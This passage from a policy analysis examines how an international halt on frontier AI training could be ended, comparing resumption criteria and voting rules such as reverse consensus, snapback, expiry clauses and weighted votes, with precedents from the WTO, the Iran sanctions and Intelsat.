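Some conditions for ending a halt give a single state a veto. If the halt ends only when a global AI project exists, and a particular state must take part in it, that state can prolong the halt by declining to join, without casting a vote. Finke says this state would have considerable influence over keeping the agreement in force.

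### MIRI's suggested conditions

Most of the conditions that Scher and colleagues suggest would give a laggard some way to stall if negotiators copied them into a treaty unchanged.

| Suggested condition | How a state could keep it unmet |
|---|---|
| A years-long record of solving alignment problems | Dispute how many years are enough, or which problems count |
| An established consensus that alignment methods work | Appoint or fund experts who disagree |
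| Strong controls on misuse and proliferation | Enforce the controls badly at home, or stage an incident |
| A globally monitored AI project that proceeds with caution | Refuse to join |
| Solutions to problems such as unemployment or geopolitical instability | Point to its own unemployment, or to its own weak position |

The first condition is the easiest to fix. Negotiators could specify a number of years and have the technical body publish predictions about how models will behave and record whether each came true. A state could still dispute whether the problems were hard enough, but not whether researchers had solved them. The condition on misuse would need a rule that no state can use its own failure to enforce the controls as a reason to prolong the halt.

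The global project is different because it needs both superpowers to take part, however it is defined. Negotiators could set it up when the halt begins, while the laggard still has to make concessions to get an agreement, or they could drop it as a condition and offer it as a benefit of resuming. The social problems in the last row are real, but each government is mostly responsible for its own labour market, and few would want their rivals' unemployment rate to decide when they could train AI.

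### Who gains from disagreement at year five?

Finke recommends deciding on the conditions later. The halt would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions that address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes in society. The parties would have to agree to these conditions. If they could not, they might agree to extend the halt by two years or to end it.

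This approach follows the model of the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, whose parties committed mainly to research and agreed on binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Finke would reverse the order, putting restrictions in force from the first day and later setting the conditions for relaxing them, because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thinned.

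The plan has an advantage over criteria written at the start. The laggard in the example needs less than five years to catch up, so under a ceiling halt it would have little left to gain in models by the time the parties had to agree. The leader would have lost its lead in models by then, but the two sides would negotiate as equals.

Finke does not settle what happens if the parties can't agree to either extend or terminate the agreement. Since it is supposed to end after five years, the halt would presumably lapse without conditions. Disagreement would then favour the government least afraid of an unconditional restart.

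Suppose that the two states' shares have stopped changing and that a restart under agreed conditions has a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe. A government that thinks the chance would be 80% if the halt lapsed would accept conditions that took up to 28 months to meet. One that thinks it would be 88% would accept about five months at most and could let the halt expire rather than agree to anything stricter, so the agreed conditions would probably be weak. If the halt instead continued without agreement, the state that loses least by waiting would gain the advantage, which is the problem the criteria were supposed to solve.

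A known end date has its own dangers. Finke notes that developers confident that the halt would lapse would use the remaining time to prepare for a burst of development, and that companies could organise their lobbying around the date. There is also little reason to expect governments to decide early whether to extend the halt. The United States and Russia, for example, extended New START, their last treaty limiting nuclear arsenals, shortly before it was due to expire.

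The parties could reduce the reward for disagreement by writing a provisional list of criteria at the outset, which would apply from year five unless they agreed on a better one. A state could then not get a lapse or an endless halt simply by refusing to negotiate. Finke does not propose this, and it would bring back the difficulty of writing criteria before anyone knows much about the problem.

### Why judgment has to remain

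That difficulty is the main argument against closed lists. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, would lift a halt once there was "justified confidence" that advanced AI development would not cause a catastrophe. They write that researchers lack even a theoretical roadmap for getting there, and that many of the safety problems are probably still unknown. A list written today could omit the most important problem. A state that discovered the omission would have no valid ground to object once developers had met every item.

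A precise number doesn't solve this. The AI Futures Project has proposed a cap of 1% existential risk per month for each frontier company, as judged by outside assessors, but nobody has a reliable way to measure such a risk. A steady 1% a month would also add up to about 11% in a year.

Nobody knows how long it would take to meet the cap either. In Gan's scenario, without further safety research, an AI that surpassed human experts would pose about 57 times the risk allowed by a cap of roughly this size. If all compute went to that research, closing the gap would take at least 17 months at the productivity Gan assumes, and 34 months if researchers were half as productive. A government that accepted the cap would not know which delay it was accepting, and a laggard might get the extra 17 months without having to object.

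The more likely the list is to be wrong, the more room there should be for judgment. In the example, the two states together lose 4.4 from a year's delay. Allowing an objection outside the list is therefore worthwhile if it would prevent a danger that lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by more than 4.4 percentage points, or by less if the states value survival for its own sake. It is easy to imagine the list missing a danger that large in a first attempt at superintelligence, but this is less likely for a fourfold increase in compute with well-understood methods.

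This favours strict lists for the early, smaller steps and more discretion for the later ones. Barnett and Scher similarly expect the range of permitted AI activities to widen during a halt as people understand the systems better. The organisation that drafts the criteria could also revise them between steps, as long as this did not reopen steps already taken.

Members would still need a way to raise unforeseen dangers. One option is to let any member stop a step once, for 30 days, for any reason it is willing to publish. The halt on that step would then continue only if the technical body found the danger credible. In the example, a month's delay is a gain of about 0.3 for the laggard and a loss of 0.6 for the leader. Some of these objections would be attempts to stall, but the leader could tolerate a loss of that size.

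## Voting rules and defaults that limit a single veto

Even if the list of resumption criteria is complete, a state can still veto resumption if members must vote to confirm that developers have met them. A state that has lost the argument before the technical body can still vote no. In MIRI's draft, where the Executive Council decides by consensus, either member could block resumption without giving a reason.

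Suppose a halt has twelve members, and the technical body certifies that a proposal to raise the training limit meets every criterion. The leader supports the proposal, while one near rival and ten states that are far behind oppose it. The proposal fails under a consensus rule, where any one of the eleven could block it alone, and under majority voting, where it loses by eleven votes to one. A majority rule protects a leader from a single laggard's veto but not from a bloc of laggards.

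### Reverse consensus in trade disputes

Under reverse consensus, a finding takes effect unless every member rejects it. The World Trade Organization has used this rule for trade disputes since 1995. Under the earlier system, a ruling needed consensus, so the country that lost could block it. The WTO's dispute rules now require members to adopt a panel's report within 60 days, unless a party appeals or all members agree to reject it. The same rule applies to appeal rulings, with a 30-day limit. The winning country takes part in the decision, so members can reject a ruling only if the winner agrees.

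In the twelve-member case, the limit would rise because the leader would not join the other eleven in rejecting the certificate. Those eleven could only put their reasons on record.

A government could still attack the system that produced the rulings. WTO members appoint the seven judges of the Appellate Body by ordinary consensus, and the United States began blocking appointments in 2017. In 2020 the US trade office, USTR, accused the judges of repeatedly breaking the members' rules, including a 90-day limit on appeals. By then the body had fewer than the three judges it needs to hear a case. A ruling under appeal can't take effect until the appeal ends, so a country that lost a case could block the ruling by appealing it.

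A laggard could do the same to a halt's technical body by refusing to approve new experts. The WTO rules have a remedy, but only for the panels that hear disputes first. If the parties can't agree on panel members within 20 days, either can ask the Director-General to appoint them. A halt agreement could have a similar rule for its experts, or let them serve until their successors take over.

### The Iran snapback

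In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the UN Security Council agreed in resolution 2231 to lift its sanctions. The resolution included a "snapback" that could restore them even if Russia or China objected. Sievers and Daws (2015), in *Will the Iran Plan of Action “snapback” provision have a wider impact*, explain that any participant in the deal could report a serious breach, after which the Council had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If it did not, the sanctions returned. A permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing that resolution, but had no veto over their return.

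Sievers and Daws point out that all five permanent members first had to accept this arrangement, since any of them could have vetoed resolution 2231. Russia and China gave up their veto over the return of sanctions in advance, in a package that also lifted existing sanctions. A laggard might likewise give up a veto when it signs a halt, if it gets something in return.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, the resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got four votes in favour and nine against, with two abstentions (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). It needed nine votes in favour to pass, so it would have failed even if no member had a veto. A week later the Security Council rejected a further extension of the relief by the same margin (United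 Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*), and the sanctions returned at the end of 27 September.

Russia and China never accepted that result. According to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), the three European governments hold that all the old sanctions are back in force, while Russia, China and Iran hold that resolution 2231 expired in October 2025 and that its expiry took the Iranian nuclear file off the Council's agenda. In September 2026 the committee that oversees the sanctions still had no chair or panel of experts, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026).

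One kind of snapback would let any member of a training halt restore the old limit after an increase. A cautious government that would otherwise fear being unable to bring back the halt could then consent to an increase more easily. With twelve members, though, the first increase would still need a vote, and it would fail unless this reassurance changed the objectors' minds.

A stalling laggard could also misuse the right to restore the limit, but it might regret doing so, because the leader would keep any stronger models it had trained in the meantime and the laggard could no longer train its own. The leader's government would also have to stop its developers, and the dispute over Iran suggests that a state may not cooperate if it rejects the legal basis for a restriction.

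The other version would apply the snapback to the restart. Once the technical body had certified a proposal, the council would vote on whether to keep the old limit, and any member could veto keeping it. The leader would do so, and the limit would rise. Nobody else would have to cooperate, since the leader's developers could then start training. A snapback is therefore likely to work better for lifting a limit than for restoring one.

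### Limits that lapse unless members renew them

An expiry date lets a state end a restriction by refusing to extend it. In 2018, ten parties, including the United States, Russia, China and the European Union, signed an agreement to keep their vessels from fishing commercially in the high seas of the central Arctic Ocean, where scientists knew little about the fish stocks. The agreement took effect in June 2021 for an initial 16 years. It then renews for five years at a time unless a party objects, so any one party can end it for all of them from 2037 onward.

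The Central Arctic Ocean agreement continues unless a party objects, unlike a halt that needs a fresh vote at each expiry date. In both cases, one determined state can end the restriction. The first chance to object has not come, so there is no evidence yet of how states use this power under the agreement. Nobody had been fishing there commercially, so the parties gave up little by waiting, whereas a leader in AI would give up a great deal.

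In the case of the twelve members, an expiry clause would let the leader end the whole halt by blocking renewal, even if the technical body had refused to issue a certificate. But until the expiry date, the other eleven could keep the limit where it was. Finke's five-year limit has a similar problem if the halt lapses when the parties disagree.

Monitoring can lapse separately from the restriction it checks. The mandate of the expert panel on the Iran sanctions was due to end on 26 September 2026. A resolution to extend it won 11 votes, but Russia and China vetoed it, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). Nichols (2026) reported in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* that they again argued that the nuclear deal had removed all UN measures against Iran. A training halt would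 have the same weakness if its inspectors needed a new mandate every year, because a single member could block renewal and leave the limit in force with nobody checking it. The inspectors' mandate should therefore last at least as long as the limit.

### Double majorities

A double majority requires support from two groups of states as well as from the members overall. The Montreal Protocol uses one for adjustments, which tighten the schedules for chemicals it already controls. If the parties can't reach consensus, two thirds of those voting can adopt an adjustment, provided they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it. The parties have so far adopted their adjustments by consensus, so the rule's effect is hard to judge. It may have encouraged compromise, since a lone objection couldn't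 block an adjustment.

This works because each group has dozens of members. If the twelve members of the halt were divided into states with frontier AI and states without, the first group would contain only the leader and its near rival. A majority would require both, so the near rival would keep its veto. Adding states that control parts of the chip supply chain, such as the Netherlands and Japan, to the first group would remove that veto, but China would probably regard such a group as stacked against it.

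A double majority reduces the power of the ten states far behind. None of them could block the proposal alone, and a leader that had won over the near rival would need only six of the ten. It could choose which six to persuade, so none of the ten could ask for much in return for its vote.

### Weighted votes and the Intelsat model

Weighted voting gives some states more votes than others. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes it for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Members would stop frontier training outside the project, though this is not a halt. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, and the eight other founding members would share 15%. The rest would go to other states in good standing and to later investors,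 but companies that invested would get no vote.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States, with 52% of the votes, could make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States could block these but could not pass them alone. With the other eight founders, it would have 67% of the votes, just enough to pass them. China could join later as a non-founding member, but even if it bought all of the 23% on offer, it could not block a decision that all the founders supported.

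The rules for raising a training limit are less clear. Members would need the project's approval for any run above 10^27 FLOP, and the project could change that threshold. The proposal's list of major decisions doesn't include changing it, so the United States could apparently do so with its own 52%. If the twelve members used these shares, the limit would rise only if the increase counted as an ordinary decision rather than a major one. If votes were proportional to compute, a leader with nine times its near rival's computing power could win in either case.

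Forethought based the proposal on Intelsat, the organisation that built a global system of communications satellites from 1964. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) reports that the United States began with 60.1% of the votes and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5%. American officials kept the negotiations out of the United Nations partly because they expected developing countries to insist on one vote per country.

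European governments accepted these terms because they lacked the technology to build a rival system and because the United States promised to renegotiate. The permanent agreement, in force from 1973, capped the American share at 40%. A near rival in AI would be in a stronger position because it could refuse to join and keep training. Intelsat's members also got satellite service in return for accepting American control, whereas a training halt mainly offers restraint. A halt with votes weighted by AI capacity might therefore fail to bind the near rival, the state whose participation matters most.

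The parties to the Montreal Protocol changed their voting rule for a similar reason. The original 1987 text required the states supporting an adjustment to account for at least half of the parties' consumption of the controlled chemicals, which favoured the industrial countries. At the London meeting in 1990, the parties replaced this requirement with the double majority. They also created the fund that helped to bring in China and India, so developing countries gained more than the new voting rule.

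### A small council

Limiting the council to a few states removes most of the vetoes. Intelsat's governing committee gave a seat to any member with a quota of at least 1.5%, and smaller members could combine their quotas to share a seat. Finke suggests a similar fallback, in which a chosen subset of the signatories can agree to move to the next phase without the rest.

If only the leader and its near rival sat on the council, the ten states far behind could no longer block the proposal or demand anything for their votes. The near rival still could, and it has the most to gain from delay. Leaving the rival off the council would prevent this, but the rival would then have little reason to sign.

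### The same proposal under each rule

The table shows each rule applied to the certified proposal. It also includes a suspensive veto, which delays a decision for a fixed time but cannot stop it.

| Rule | Who can block the increase | If nobody agrees | Result | Error that becomes more likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Any member | Limit stays | Fails | Needless delay |
| Reverse consensus | All twelve together | Limit rises | Rises | Unsafe restart |
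| Snapback that restores the limit | Any member, before or after the increase | Limit stays or returns | Fails | Needless delay |
| Snapback that lifts the limit | All twelve together | Limit rises | Rises | Unsafe restart |
| Expiry unless renewed | Any member until the expiry date, then only all twelve | Whole halt ends at the expiry date | Fails, then the halt lapses | Unsafe restart |
| Double majority | The leader, the near rival or any five others | Limit stays | Fails | Needless delay |
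| Weighted votes, ordinary decision | The leader | Limit stays | Rises | Unsafe restart |
| Weighted votes, major decision | The leader, or others with over a third of the votes | Limit stays | Fails | Needless delay |
| Council of two | The leader or the near rival | Limit stays | Fails | Needless delay |
| Suspensive veto of six months | Any member, for six months | Limit rises after six months | Rises late | Some of each |

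With so many states opposed, the default matters more than the threshold. Every rule that keeps the limit in place when members disagree blocks the increase, except the ordinary weighted vote, which the leader controls. If the near rival were the only objector, however, a two-thirds majority would be enough to raise the limit without letting the leader act alone.

### What a default of resumption costs

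Reverse consensus makes the technical body's judgment almost final. Suppose, as in the earlier table of errors, that the technical body and the near rival are each right 80% of the time about whether a restart is safe, and that the leader always wants to restart. If a restart needs both the technical body's certificate and an honest rival's consent, the chance of approving an unsafe restart is 4% and the chance of blocking a safe one is 36%. If it needs only the certificate, both chances are 20%.

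Switching from consensus to reverse consensus looks better if the rival is stalling, because its veto would block every safe restart under a consensus rule. But reverse consensus would stop as many unsafe restarts as an honest rival's veto only if the technical body caught 96% of them, which would require close access to the leading models. Chatham House argues that China can't accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential model weights, so the body might not get the access that would justify giving it so much power.

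Reverse consensus also lets one state override eleven. It may be reasonable to ignore a near rival that wants time to catch up, but the ten states far behind are harder to dismiss because their caution is more likely to be sincere. A milder rule would let nine of the twelve members reject a certificate. In this case the eleven would reject it, and the limit would stay. But if the ten rely on the near rival for their AI models, they may simply be voting with their supplier, and this rule would give the rival its veto back.

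An expiry date has a different drawback, because it lets the leader demand concessions. In the running example, suppose the halt is about to lapse and training without agreed safeguards has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe. With shares of 70% and 30%, a lapse is worth 56.0 to the leader and 24.0 to the laggard. Renewing the halt for a year, followed by an agreed restart, is worth 55.6 and 30.0. By renewing, the leader would lose 0.4 and the laggard would gain 6.0. The laggard would therefore concede up to 6.0 for the leader's consent, perhaps by accepting tighter chip controls, whereas the leader would have conceded up to 7.4 for the laggard's consent when the halt continued by default.

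The laggard would pay more if it thought a lapse was more dangerous. If it put the chance of avoiding catastrophe after a lapse at 60%, but accepted the example's figure for a restart in a year, a lapse would be worth 18.0 to it and it would pay up to 12.0 for the extra year. The leader's threat is therefore most profitable when other governments are most convinced that the halt is still needed. If the two failed to agree on a price, the halt would end even if no one had shown that training was safe.

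Governments used a default as leverage in the Iran deal. Before the vote in September 2025, the British government offered to extend resolution 2231 if Iran cooperated with nuclear inspectors again, addressed concerns about its uranium stockpile and returned to serious negotiations. Iran did not meet the conditions, and the sanctions came back. This default favoured the states that wanted restrictions, but an expiry date on a training halt would give the same kind of leverage to a leading state that wanted to resume training.

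### A veto that only delays

A suspensive veto lets objectors delay a decision but not block it permanently. Intelsat had a form of this veto. Article V of its treaty, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), required at least 12.5 votes beyond those of the largest member for important decisions. For some of these, including certain budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 if the committee had not decided within 60 days.

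The numbers were chosen so that the Europeans could delay a decision for two months, after which the United States could pass it with the support of Canada, Australia and Japan, which together held 8.5% of the votes. The United States still could not pass a decision alone. Forethought reports that the committee made most of its decisions unanimously, which may mean that the rule encouraged compromise or that the members seldom disagreed much.

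For a training halt, a delay of about six months seems reasonable. In the running example, the laggard gains 1.5 from this delay and the leader loses 3.8, so the laggard could still ask for something in return for dropping its objection, but much less than if it could block the restart until it caught up. An agreed restart after six months would still be worth 59.2 to the leader, compared with 58.0 for leaving at once in the earlier exit example, so a six-month veto should not make the leader leave.

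All objections to a proposal would have to run at the same time. If each of the eleven opponents could delay it for six months in turn, they could hold it up for five and a half years.

The delay makes a restart safer only if someone uses it to check the certificate. Suppose six months of outside testing had an even chance of exposing a mistaken certificate, which the technical body would then withdraw. The chance of approving an unsafe restart would fall from 20% to 10%, still above the 4% that an honest rival's full veto would achieve. The agreement should therefore give objectors access to the evidence during the delay.

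A stricter version would follow Intelsat and require the leader to find some support once the delay ended, say from any two of the other eleven members. This would prevent the near rival from blocking the increase alone and the leader from imposing it alone. Because the leader could turn to any of the ten states far behind, none of them could hold out for a large payment, as each could if its consent were essential. The near rival might offer them cheap models or chips to withhold their support, but it would need at least nine of the ten to block the increase. Two votes are a weak safeguard if the leader can buy them, but it would at least have to persuade or pay someone outside its own government. The six-month delay alone is probably enough for a small early increase, but the extra requirement seems worth the risk of a longer halt for the last steps towards superintelligence.
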